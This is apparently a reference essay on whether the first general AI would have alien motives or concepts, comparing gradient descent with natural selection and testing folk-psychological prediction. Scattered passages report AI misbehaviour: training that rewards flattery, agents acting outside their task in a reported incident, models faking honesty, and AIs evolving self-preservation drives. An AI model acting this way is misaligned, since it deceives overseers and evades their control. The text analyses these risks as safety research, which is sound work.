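# How alien the first general AI might be: its motives and perception compared with those of evolved minds

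## What would make an artificial mind alien?

People explain and predict one another's behavior in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, which philosophers call folk psychology. They also assume that the physical world contains solid objects that persist when nobody is looking and collide when they meet. Both habits come from evolution and a biological brain. An artificial intelligence (AI) has neither an evolutionary history nor a biological brain, though today's systems learn from vast amounts of human writing and pictures. A general AI is one that can do most kinds of intellectual work a person can, including work outside its specific training. It is an open question how well human ways of understanding minds and dividing the world into objects will fit the first such AI.

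An artificial mind could be alien in its motives or in how it perceives the world. Suppose one machine runs a chain of factories, and everything it does is aimed at making more paperclips. No person would want that for its own sake, but anyone who knows the goal can predict much of what the machine will do, for instance that it will buy steel wire and work around a manager who would like to switch to staples. Suppose a second machine plans freight deliveries well, but internally groups shipments in ways that cut across every category a dispatcher knows. Engineers can detect when one of these groupings is active, and can suppress it and watch the routes change, but they still cannot say what the shipments in it have in common.

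The paperclip maker is alien in its motives, if a motive is whatever inside a system steers it towards some actions or outcomes, whether or not the system feels it. The freight planner is alien in its concepts, though its motive may be as ordinary as on-time delivery. A machine can also have familiar aims and categories and be alien only in its origin and its strengths and weaknesses. Whether its experience is alien is a separate question. Thomas Nagel argued in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) that even a full physical account of a bat would leave people ignorant of what being one is like. Motives and concepts in the senses used here do not depend on whether an AI has experiences, so the question of experience can be left for later.

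*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions and adds a case that is easy to confuse with the freight planner. An AI might produce a scientific idea that no human community was likely to reach but that any specialist can understand once it is written down. The freight planner's groupings, by contrast, are what the paper calls xeno-representations, and it treats whether trained models contain any as an empirical question. An AI can easily be alien in one of these senses but not another. An inhuman origin, for example, does not entail inhuman motives, and a fair amount of confusion comes from treating evidence of one kind of alienness as evidence of another.

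### How engineers produce an AI

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network uses a long series of simple arithmetic operations to turn one list of numbers, representing a text or a picture, into another, representing an answer. The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers called parameters, billions of them in a large system, and their values determine what the network does. Engineers use a computer to set these values rather than choosing them by hand. The computer starts with random values, runs examples through the network and measures the error in its output. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts each one a little in that direction. This procedure, repeated an immense number of times, is called gradient descent.

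In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model (the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) learns to predict text, most of it written by people. For example, a passage might stop after "the glass rolled off the table and". The model's error is small if it gave a high probability to the word that actually came next. Grammar narrows the options a little, but narrowing them further takes something that works like knowledge of glasses and floors.

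The later phases of training, called post-training, turn the predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks with tools. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. If flattering the rater earns a high score, training strengthens flattery, even if nobody intended it.

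During training, the network develops representations, which are patterns of activity that track some feature of the input and affect what the network does. Some of them depend on chunking, the grouping of raw input into units treated as single things. A language model typically receives its text in tokens, fragments often several letters long, so "strawberry" arrives as a few pieces rather than ten letters. A system's world model is the internal structure it uses to predict how the world is and how it will change. The freight planner chunks its shipments oddly, so it has an odd world model, whatever its goals may be.

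Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that by September 2026 language models could operate computers, collaborate with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took the company's agents between four and eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

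### The space of possible minds

The idea that minds could differ far more than human minds do is older than today's AI. In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". According to Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman wanted researchers to stop dividing the universe into things with minds and things without, and to chart the similarities and differences among what he called "behaving systems". They would survey what various minds can do, then explain the findings by the different virtual machines (roughly, the software-like organisation) behind each. Sloman expected many discontinuities rather than a smooth scale or a two-way split. Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, counts as possible minds the animals of this planet, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and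 every kind of AI that people might build.

Sloman was interested in the structure of the space of possible minds, but the version that later shaped debates about AI is mostly about its size. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes a map on which all of humanity is a tiny dot. The dot is surrounded by a region of smarter beings whom people would still recognise as people, then a region of what those beings might grow into, and then the great bulk of possible minds. He thinks "What will AIs do?" is a trick question because "AI" is not a natural class, just as "everything except ducks" is not. He writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

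The argument rests on simple arithmetic. There are up to two to the trillionth power possible minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits. A claim that *all* minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that *at least one* mind does it has that many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later version of the argument on a reference site, uses only a billion yes-or-no design choices and acknowledges that one can still ask what most designs would have in common.

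The argument works well against sweeping claims. Someone who insists that any sufficiently clever machine would see that paperclips are pointless is generalising about all possible minds, usually from how they imagine they would react in the machine's place. The argument gives good reason to think a paperclip maker is possible, but much less reason to expect one.

Counting possible minds does not measure how much they differ. Yampolskiy proves that the space of minds is infinite by taking a mind whose favourite number is N, copying it with the favourite number changed to N+1, and repeating. The proof works if one differing fact makes a different mind, but the minds it produces differ only in their favourite number. The petunia comparison has a similar weakness, because whether two things share parts is little evidence of how alike they are overall. Yudkowsky supports the comparison with ATP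 synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Phil Goetz, who accepted that the space of minds is very large, replied in the comments that every English document contains the word "the", which hardly makes *Hamlet* closer to an English restaurant menu than to a play from another country.

The bigger gap is between "most possible minds are unlike ours" and "the first one anybody builds will probably be unlike ours". The second follows from the first only if building an AI is like drawing at random from all possible minds, and "at random" means nothing until the method of drawing is specified. The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated the problem with chords, straight lines joining two points on a circle. He asked how likely a random chord is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle.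 The answer is one third if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, one half if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, and one quarter if you pick the chord's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle, even though the set of possible chords is the same each time. Possible minds are harder still, because one can list them by program, by parameter values or by goals, and a uniform draw from one list will look lopsided on another.

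A defender of the map seems right to reply that humanlike minds would be rare under nearly any draw that does not build in human features from the start. But training does build some in, and Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, attacks the map on this point in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope notes that real data with very many dimensions almost never fill their space. They lie along thin, tangled strands with huge gaps between them. He expects the powerful minds that people could build in the near future to do the same, for two reasons. First, few learning methods work. Researchers have tried evolved architectures, networks that edit their own parameters, learned replacements for gradient descent and many other methods, mostly with poor results. Second, the training data come largely from one kind of source, human text. Pope adds that the successful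 methods resemble the brain's, combining a lot of prediction with a little reinforcement learning.

Pope's experimental evidence is striking, but it supports only part of his conclusion. In one study he cites, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters while adjusting only 40 numbers. In another, researchers stitched together parts of networks from separate training runs. Results like these suggest that networks with similar training end up similar to each other, but they don't show that the networks end up similar to people. For that, Pope needs his points about human text and the parallel with the brain, and the parallel was easier to draw in 2023, when reinforcement learning was a smaller part of training. Yampolskiy agrees that human-engineered minds occupy only a tiny region of the space of possible minds, but he still finds "incredible richness and diversity"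 within it. Even a tiny part of that space can be much larger than the part human minds occupy.

The linguist Philip Resnik has a thought experiment that emphasizes the data a mind learns from. Aliens arrive on Earth and learn to produce language by reading everything people ever wrote, and scientists get to probe their brains. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to Resnik and other commentators about what language models can teach linguists, rejects the intuition that such a brain would be too different to be informative, but grants that convergence may be possible in theory and still not happen. Similarly, the space-of-minds argument removes the presumption that an AI will be like us without creating a presumption that it will be different.

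### Arguments from how AI is built

More recent writers focus less on the size of the space of possible minds and more on what determines a mind's place in it. In a short post, *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes animal intelligence as a single point, or at most a little cloud, produced by one very specific kind of optimisation. He thinks commercial selection shapes language models far more than biological evolution does. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate any part of its training text. Reinforcement learning gives it an urge to guess what task it faces and collect the reward. Companies then test versions of the model on many users and favour whatever brings more people back each day, which Karpathy says leaves a model that "deeply craves an upvote from the average user".

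"Craves" is probably shorthand, since selection for approval guarantees only agreeable behaviour, which a habit of agreeable phrasing could produce as well as a craving could. Even read literally, the motives on Karpathy's list are closer to the paperclip maker's than to anything inscrutable, because they are strange but can be named in plain English. He also admits that the picture is muddled because these systems were trained on human artifacts. He has tried calling them ghosts or spirits to show that they are not animals but have some relation to them.

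He also has an explanation for their uneven abilities. An animal that fails at any of a great many tasks may die, so evolution pushes towards all-round competence. A language model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry", as models notoriously did, pays no such price. (Chunking the word into tokens cannot have helped.)

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) centre their account on this unevenness in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them, they deny that minds fall on a single scale. They treat general intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions. If they are right, no sharp line will mark the arrival of the first general AI, and it will probably be far better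 than people at some things while failing at others that look easy.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel contrast strange intelligence with familiar intelligence, which can be familiar in two ways. A system is *outwardly* familiar if it acts as people do on tasks that take intelligence, and *inwardly* familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. Their main illustration comes from image classifiers, networks that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier change its label by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond to these alterations consistently, picking up real features of the data that human eyes miss. This counts against critics who took such failures as proof that the networks had understood nothing. The classifiers had agreed with people on ordinary pictures, which hid the inward difference. Chilson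 and Schwitzgebel point out that people have optical illusions too, and that nobody treats these as evidence of stupidity.

So far this is good evidence about abilities, and some evidence about how networks divide up what they are given. The paper goes further and argues that octopuses are already hard to understand, even though they, like people, are embodied animals that have to move about, find food and mate. AI shares none of that, has a different substrate and gets its goals from its makers, so the paper concludes that it would be the strangest intelligence anyone has yet met. This argument leaves out human writing, the most obvious thing that a language model shares with people and an octopus does not. Goals that come from human makers might also be easier to understand than an octopus's.

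Pachocki's essay of September 2026 carries more weight than most writing of this kind because he runs research at one of the leading laboratories. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", produced by repeating one simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the result, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but they cannot describe its overall working in terms they fully understand. Pierucci and colleagues cite the essay as an example of alienness in capability, but Pachocki's main worry concerns values. He separates goal alignment, whether an AI tries to accomplish the task it is given, from value alignment, whether it holds to high-level principles when instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is new. He argues that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than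 human intelligence, nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default, or that it "generalizes from them in a human-like manner".

An artificial mind could be alien in how it applies what it has learned to new cases. Most children who are told not to take a classmate's pencil work out for themselves that the eraser is off limits too, as adults expect. A network also extends what it learned to cases that its training never covered, but nothing guarantees that it will do so in the way people expect, and the more capable it becomes, the further its work takes it from its training cases. Pachocki describes an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, in which the agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people into helping them but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. He also warns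 that a model whose reasoning looks well-meaning can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend that reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal.

Neither example looks especially alien. Many people follow a rule that was drilled into them but ignore its spirit elsewhere, and rationalising is a common human failing. Pachocki's argument establishes only that familiar-looking behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions, which is a more modest claim than his title makes. He says that no satisfactory theory of generalisation exists and that researchers are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. In the meantime, he suggests, checking how a model behaves and reasons arguably matters more than the methods used to align it.

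## What shaped human motives that does not shape an AI's?

Pachocki's warning rests on the claim that human and machine intelligence come from fundamentally different processes. Human motives come from natural selection, which acted for hundreds of millions of years on animals that had to eat, mate and, in some species, get along with one another. Like natural selection, gradient descent blindly adjusts a system's internals according to how well the system performs. But the two processes differ in what they adjust and in what counts as performing well, and people disagree about which of these differences matter for motives.

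### From genes to drives

A gene variant tends to spread if the animals carrying it leave more surviving offspring than the animals without it. Genes affect behaviour indirectly. They guide the making of proteins, which affect how cells grow and connect, and some of those cells form brain circuits. The circuits respond to signals from the body and the outside world by pushing the animal towards certain actions. Selection acts on these steps only through their effect on how many surviving offspring the animal leaves.

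Human genes also hold far too little information to list every connection in the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), and the figures here come from *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A complete table of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* takes roughly 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million, so its genes could in principle specify every connection. The human genome is only about ten times larger, but a list of the connections in the human cortex would need at least 10^15 bits, 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold. Human genes must therefore specify rules for wiring, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", rather than individual connections.

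Wiring rules can still produce specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and Zador notes that pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. He also explains why selection would favour innate behaviour. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth, and a rival starts at 50 percent and needs a month of learning to catch up, more of the rival's young will die in that month.

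Researchers have traced in some detail how the body produces hunger. According to *Brain circuits for promoting homeostatic and non-homeostatic appetites*, the stomach releases the hormone ghrelin before meals, and fat tissue releases the hormone leptin roughly in proportion to the body's fat stores. Cells called AgRP neurons, in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, become active when the body is short of energy. Cassano, Barrile and colleagues (2025), in *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, cut the food of some mice to 40 percent of normal and offered them saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Over several days, the underfed mice drank more and more of it. The researchers then used a drug to activate the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice, and those mice drank more saccharin too. The drive presumably evolved because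 eating supplies energy, but here it made mice drink something that supplies none.

Lust works in a similar way. Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, used light to stimulate a group of hypothalamic neurons in male mice. The mice tried to mount females, other males, and even a ball or a toy mouse. Numbing a mouse's face stopped the mounting, but darkness did not, so the trigger was the touch of a solid object rather than the sight of a mate. In the wild, a solid, mouse-sized thing that an aroused male bumps into is usually another mouse, so this simple trigger was reliable enough for natural selection to keep.

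Neither of these circuits needs any idea of offspring. Yudkowsky points out in an older essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, that a creature which valued only reproduction is possible in principle. It would need no separate hunger, because it would know that starving animals don't reproduce, and it wouldn't invent condoms or cookies. Quintin Pope gives a good reason why selection never produced such a creature. No ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so they could not vary in how much they cared about it, and selection can only favour traits that vary. Animals also had to eat long before any of them could reason that having descendants requires food.

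The origin of friendship and concern for status is much less certain. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that early humans and their ancestors, who needed to predict who would help or betray them, used their own brains as models of other people's. This was the easiest method because their brains were so similar. On this account, modelling others' feelings was never fully separate from the modeller's own feelings, which is why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. In humans, feelings for friends, mates and family then blurred together into a more general goodwill.

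Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, proposes a more specific mechanism in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He suggests that one innate circuit makes it rewarding to think that a friend is happy, and that a special case of the same mechanism makes it rewarding to think that the friend admires you. He calls these Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and derives compassion from the first and pride and status-seeking from the second. Byrnes admits that the idea needs far more experimental data. Researchers can make a mouse hungry or amorous by stimulating a known group of cells, but no comparable evidence yet supports his account of friendship. Still, it is plausible that people came to want allies and a good reputation for their own sake because both helped them survive and raise children.

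### The same steps in a neural network

Training a network also depends on a measure of success, but gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network instead of selecting among many different ones.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The genome | Every parameter of the network |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | Low error or a high score on training tasks |
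| What comes between the change and the behaviour | Growth of a body and brain, then a lifetime of learning | Running the network |
| When feedback arrives | Over a lifetime | After each batch of examples |
| What a failed attempt contributes | The removal of its genes | Information about which way to adjust |

A language model does not need food during pretraining, and the next batch of text arrives whatever it does, so a circuit that made it seek energy would not improve its predictions. It can learn a great deal about hunger from what people have written, but that is different from having the drive built in. The same goes for lust, since a model's parameters are not passed on through mating.

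An AI also lacks the shortcut to empathy that evolution gave humans, who can imagine another person's feelings as their own. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a network cannot work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, because it has no toes and no pain signals. It has to model people from scratch, as something unlike itself. This removes one reason to expect that an AI that understands a person's pain will also care about it, though understanding and caring could still develop together in some other way.

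Gradient descent and natural selection both tend to produce proxies for what they select for. Selection for offspring left mice with a taste for sweetness. Training for high scores can likewise leave a network steered by something that only accompanied high scores, such as flattering human raters. The human case therefore gives some reason to expect proxies in an AI, but it is little help in guessing which ones, because human proxies came from circumstances that training does not reproduce.

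### The bottleneck argument

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent would be unlikely to produce human values even if people trained AIs in an exact copy of the ancestral human environment, because gradient descent can use solutions that natural selection could not.

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each takes 2 bits:

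3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes.

For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example, has 405 billion parameters. At a standard 16 bits each:

405 billion × 16 bits = 6.48 trillion bits, or about 810 gigabytes.

The model has roughly 1,000 times more room. The gap in useful information may be wider still, since much of the genome is repetitive.

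An animal may survive better if it looks like a good friend. It could follow a detailed guide to faking friendship, covering what to say to whom, when betrayal is safe and how to avoid getting caught. Or it could care about its friends, which would make it act friendly in countless situations without a separate instruction for each. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the guide would not fit in the genome, whereas genes that produce real friendship are a simpler solution. They make the same case for honesty. People had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe, so selection sometimes produced people who care about honesty itself. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it does not have to make an AI care about friends or honesty to make it appear friendly or honest.

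The arithmetic is sound, and biologists have good evidence that genes encode compact rules. Shuvaev and colleagues also showed on a small scale that compact rules can encode a skill. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached about 98 percent accuracy. They then trained a second network, a "genome" with about 2,000 parameters, to generate the connections of the first. A digit network built entirely from this genome got 94 percent right before any further training. With an even smaller genome, about a thousandth of the size of the network it described, accuracy was still 79 percent.

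The compressed network also relied on patterns that looked like general edge detectors, while the uncompressed one had patterns that looked more like individual digits. This fits the idea that a bottleneck favours general solutions over long lists of special cases. The compressed digit network was slightly slower than a fresh one at learning to recognise clothing, but in a separate test, early layers compressed after training on photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers. Both the "genome" and the network were trained by gradient descent, so the experiment illustrates the effect of a bottleneck, not of natural selection.

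The step from general solutions to friendship is conjecture. Nobody has measured how much genetic information it takes to build a sincere friend compared with a convincing fake. The genes would presumably leave most of the details to learning, so a drive to exploit others might be just as compact. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that lions, whose genome is about the same size as ours, routinely kill the cubs of rivals. A bottleneck is clearly not enough to produce kindness. At most, it helped in combination with the social life of one line of primates.

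Yudkowsky and Soares's last step, inferring that gradient descent will not produce what it does not need, is also uncertain. A network with room for a million special cases may still learn a general rule, and they concede that gradient descent has some bias towards simpler solutions. They think this bias is much weaker than natural selection's. They may well be right, but a network's storage capacity alone doesn't show that. They also suggest that the language models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, but they call this a "wild guess", and by August 2025 they thought newer models were less shallow.

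### Is the genome the right thing to compare?

A trained network is much closer to a finished mind than a genome is. *Lost in translation*, a paper on the limits of treating brains as alike, cites an estimate of about 10^14 bits for the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, and describes even that as too low. By that estimate, the brain has about 15 times the storage of the 405-billion-parameter model. So although the genome limits what people start with, they have ample room to learn when lying benefits them, and some learn it very well.

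In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, 2021), Byrnes proposes matching the parts up differently. The human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train an AI, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained system. Engineers do the job evolution did, so evolution has no counterpart inside the machine. If Byrnes is right, the AI's "genome" is probably even smaller than ours, so it has a bottleneck too, but millions of years of selection haven't filled it with social instincts.

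On this view, the counterpart of hunger, pain and the other innate drives is the reward function, the part of the code that determines what earns a high score in reinforcement learning. Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates how much depends on this small piece of code with AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. AlphaZero gets better at winning if a win earns +1 and a loss −1, and better at losing if the two numbers are swapped. People can therefore give an AI drives that no animal has ever had and leave out drives that animals do have. Byrnes expects developers to start with whatever is easy and obvious.

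People can't necessarily give an AI whatever drive they like. Byrnes notes that a penalty for lying, which sounds wise, is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous, because the program can only punish the lies it detects. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that reliably produces concern for others. People also write only part of what rewards today's language models. As a commenter on Byrnes's essay noted, developers write a specification of good behaviour and another language model interprets it to produce the scores, whereas the human genome builds reward circuits without any such interpreter.

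Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, object to the evolutionary comparison for a related reason. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through learning rules and reward circuits that formed those values together with experience. Pope argues that once you know a person's circuits, learning process and upbringing, you learn nothing more about what they will value from their evolutionary history. Training an AI is therefore more like a person growing up than like a species evolving. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* attributes to Pope the similar point that training resembles one continuous lifetime, whereas evolution discards almost everything each generation learns.

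The comparison with growing up gives more hopeful evidence. Someone who grew up loving dogs usually doesn't want a world without dogs, even after becoming much more powerful. Turner suggests that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so a value can form only around something the learner can think about. A child can think about lollipops and so can come to value them. Early humans couldn't think about genetic fitness, so evolution's failure to make people care about it is weak evidence about whether training can make an AI care about something it does understand.

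This is a strong reply to anyone who treats human evolution as a precedent for training going wrong, but a weaker argument that an AI's motives will be familiar. Pope accepts that a snake with human-level intelligence, raised in human society, would probably learn to value very different things from a child with the same experiences, because it would lack human reward circuits. An AI also lacks those circuits. If anything, the reply shifts the focus from evolution's history to the reward circuits it produced, which Byrnes had already emphasized.

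Pope and Turner start from the same fact as Yudkowsky and Soares: gradient descent adjusts the mind itself, while evolution works through a genome. To Pope, this suggests that training controls values better than evolution did. Yudkowsky and Soares take it to mean that training is free to find solutions unlike ours. The disagreement depends on what the direct adjustment responds to, which is only the network's output. If a caring network and a merely well-informed one would give the same answers throughout training, they have the same error. Which one training produces then depends on which is easier for gradient descent to reach, and neither side has shown which one that is.

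### An AI without animal drives

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about organising advanced AI, thinks both sides assume too much. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he argues that people imagine a powerful AI as a creature because every intelligence they have met was one. Every ancestor of every living thing survived long enough to reproduce, so survival underlies everything else about living things. Developers select parameters, network designs, training methods and data for their usefulness on tasks, not for the system's own persistence.

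An AI might have no foundational drives, only the ability to work on whatever it is asked to do. A single application can combine dozens of models that run for a moment and stop. Many copies can share what each has learned, so knowledge can last without any one copy needing to survive. Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, which people selected for being useful and pleasing, often making them less able to live in the wild. The comparison may understate his case, because breeders began with wolves and wild cattle that already had a full set of animal drives, whereas a network begins with random numbers.

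The AI pioneer Yann LeCun holds a similar view. A forum essay called *The Selfish Machine* quotes him as saying that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. Boudry and Friederich's 2024 paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, describes him as arguing that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection, which will give them instincts for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. Whether that happens depends on what determines which systems get copied. If companies copy the models that customers like, selection favours models that please customers. Selection would look much more like evolution in the wild if systems could copy themselves and those best at avoiding deletion left the most copies.

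Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, including survival, because they imitate people who do, because reinforcement learning rewards it or because someone designs them that way. He regards these as contingent patterns that developers can change, unlike an animal's foundational drives. He seems right about where these drives come from, but a contingent motive can still steer a system. He also says he only needs to show that *some* ways of building capable AI avoid creature-like drives. That is enough to refute the claim that such drives are inevitable, but the motives of the first general AI depend on what its developers build, and they may want an agent that pursues goals for months.

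### What neurons and a body add

Yudkowsky and Soares think that how a mind gets its shape matters much more than whether it runs on living cells or computer chips. Someone who had only ever seen biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and blood, because arms made of living tissue do. A metal arm with an electric motor does the same lifting without either. In their discussion of gradient descent, they likewise trace the gap between AIs and animals to the difference between training and natural selection, rather than between transistors and biochemicals.

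Hunger shows how a difference in material can be separated from a difference in motive. The hormones ghrelin and leptin tie a brain's activity to the state of its body, and nothing in an ordinary language model does this. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa* reports that stimulating AgRP neurons makes an animal eat, sets off food-seeking it has learned and, if no food is available, creates a state it tries to avoid. Cassano and colleagues changed only the signal. Their well-fed mice did not need energy, but they behaved as if hungry because the right cells were active. Hunger as a motive therefore depends on what the signal does in the brain, and a different material could in principle carry a signal with the same effect. A delivery robot whose reward fell as its battery ran down might learn to seek out chargers, plan its routes around them and interrupt other work to reach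 one, though whether it would feel anything is a separate question.

Neurons are also slow. Some of the cells that Salay and colleagues recorded fired about 20 times a second on average at their most active, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles a second. Brains also have to run on very little power, around 20 watts, which must come from food. These limits affect how quickly and how much a mind can compute, but they don't directly set its goals. They may have influenced human motives indirectly, since quick reactions such as fear or disgust help an animal that can't deliberate for long. An AI company also pays for electricity and may train its models to give shorter answers, but that training would not teach a model to get tired.

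A body matters more directly for the social drives. Byrnes warns in his notes on human-like social drives that human social instincts have always operated in people who grew up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same instincts might lead to different behaviour in an AI. He thinks people recognise one another partly through innate responses to faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch, and that these responses help determine who gets their sympathy. Even if engineers copied sympathy into an AI, they would still have to give it a way to pick out whom to sympathise with. Byrnes worries that the AI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

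## When do beliefs and desires fail to explain a mind?

An AI with no hunger, body or innate sympathy could still be easy to predict. People predict what chess programs and rival companies will do without supposing that either feels what a person feels. Folk psychology can work as a method of prediction even for quite strange minds, but only if they meet certain conditions, which an AI might not.

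### Predicting from reasons

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. You treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and history, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. If Ana wants to be at work by nine and has heard that the bridge is closed, you can predict that she will probably leave early and take the tunnel, without knowing anything about her neurons.

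Dennett compared this with two other strategies. You can predict a thing from its physical state and the laws of physics, or from what someone designed it to do, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set. Neither helps much against a chess program, because the physics is too complicated to work out and few players could follow the code. But if you assume the program wants to win and can see the threats on the board, you can often guess its next move. Dennett thought there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers also require something else, such as the right kind of internal cause, but on either view the method is judged by how well it predicts.

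Whether an explanation predicts well is a better test than whether it feels natural, because people attribute beliefs and desires far too readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Anyone can tell a story like this about a chatbot after the fact, but it counts as evidence only if it also predicts something that a cruder method would have missed.

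### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Ana is an easy case because she shares a language and a city with the person predicting her. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker without knowing her beliefs or what her words meant. Knowing either would let you work out the other, but you start with neither. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version about a man called Karl. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter sees only behaviour, while Lewis's knows every physical fact about Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts.

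Even a complete record of behaviour can't settle what someone believes and wants, because almost any desire fits almost any action if you adjust the beliefs. A man who stands in the rain with a closed umbrella may want to get wet. Or he may want to stay dry but not have noticed the rain, or think that open umbrellas attract lightning.

Davidson narrowed the options with the principle of charity, by which the interpreter presumes that the stranger is broadly consistent and mostly right about everyday matters, by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis extended the principle to desires. Roughly, the interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires she would have had if she had lived his life, including the mistakes that such a life would explain.

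Charity in this sense means assuming that the stranger divides the world into roughly the same things as we do, such as rain and umbrellas, and wants things that a person could come to want. Lewis's version is especially awkward to apply to a language model, because it is hard to imagine what you would want if you had spent your life predicting the next word of trillions of words of text, and then had whatever scored well strengthened in you. A language model uses human words, which removes much of Davidson's original problem, but those words may not accurately describe what steers it.

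### Three ways for the method to fail

Imagine an AI that runs a botanical garden. It controls the heating, lamps and watering, orders supplies and moves plants around on robot carts.

Suppose first that the AI wants as many flowers as possible to open on Tuesdays. Gardeners who interpret it charitably will start by guessing, wrongly, that it wants healthy plants or happy visitors. But the AI has ordinary beliefs about buds, lamps and calendars, and it pursues its odd goal in an ordinary way. Once someone notices the dates, the gardeners can predict that it will chill the buds over the weekend and favour species whose flowering it can time. They can even predict what it will do with a species it has never grown. As with the paperclip maker, knowing the goal is enough for the method to work again.

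Suppose the AI keeps rearranging the garden until it reaches some internal state, and then stops. As with the freight planner's groupings, engineers can detect that state but can't say what the finished gardens have in common. The gardeners can still predict that the AI will repair a broken cart and reorder pots before they run out. With enough records, a statistical model might predict which of two familiar layouts the AI would keep. But when the first orchids arrive, nobody can say where the AI will put them, or whether it would rather have none. The AI has a goal and reasonable beliefs about how to reach it, but the gardeners lack the concept needed to state the goal.

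In the third case the AI has no stable goal. On Monday it moves the roses to the south bed, and on Wednesday it moves them back. Its choice depends on which bed the instructions mention first, how they are worded and how long it has been working. Each move looks purposeful, so a gardener who insists on finding a goal will keep inventing subtler ones to explain the reversals. A table showing that the AI picks the first-listed bed seven times in ten would predict its moves better. The gardeners also can't count on it to stock up on supplies, since by tomorrow it may have dropped the plan that needs them. Their best hope is to study how its training produced these habits, which means falling back on Dennett's design strategy.

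Real minds can fail in more than one of these ways at once, and to different degrees. People's choices shift with the wording of a question, but usually not so much that their friends stop explaining those choices by beliefs and desires.

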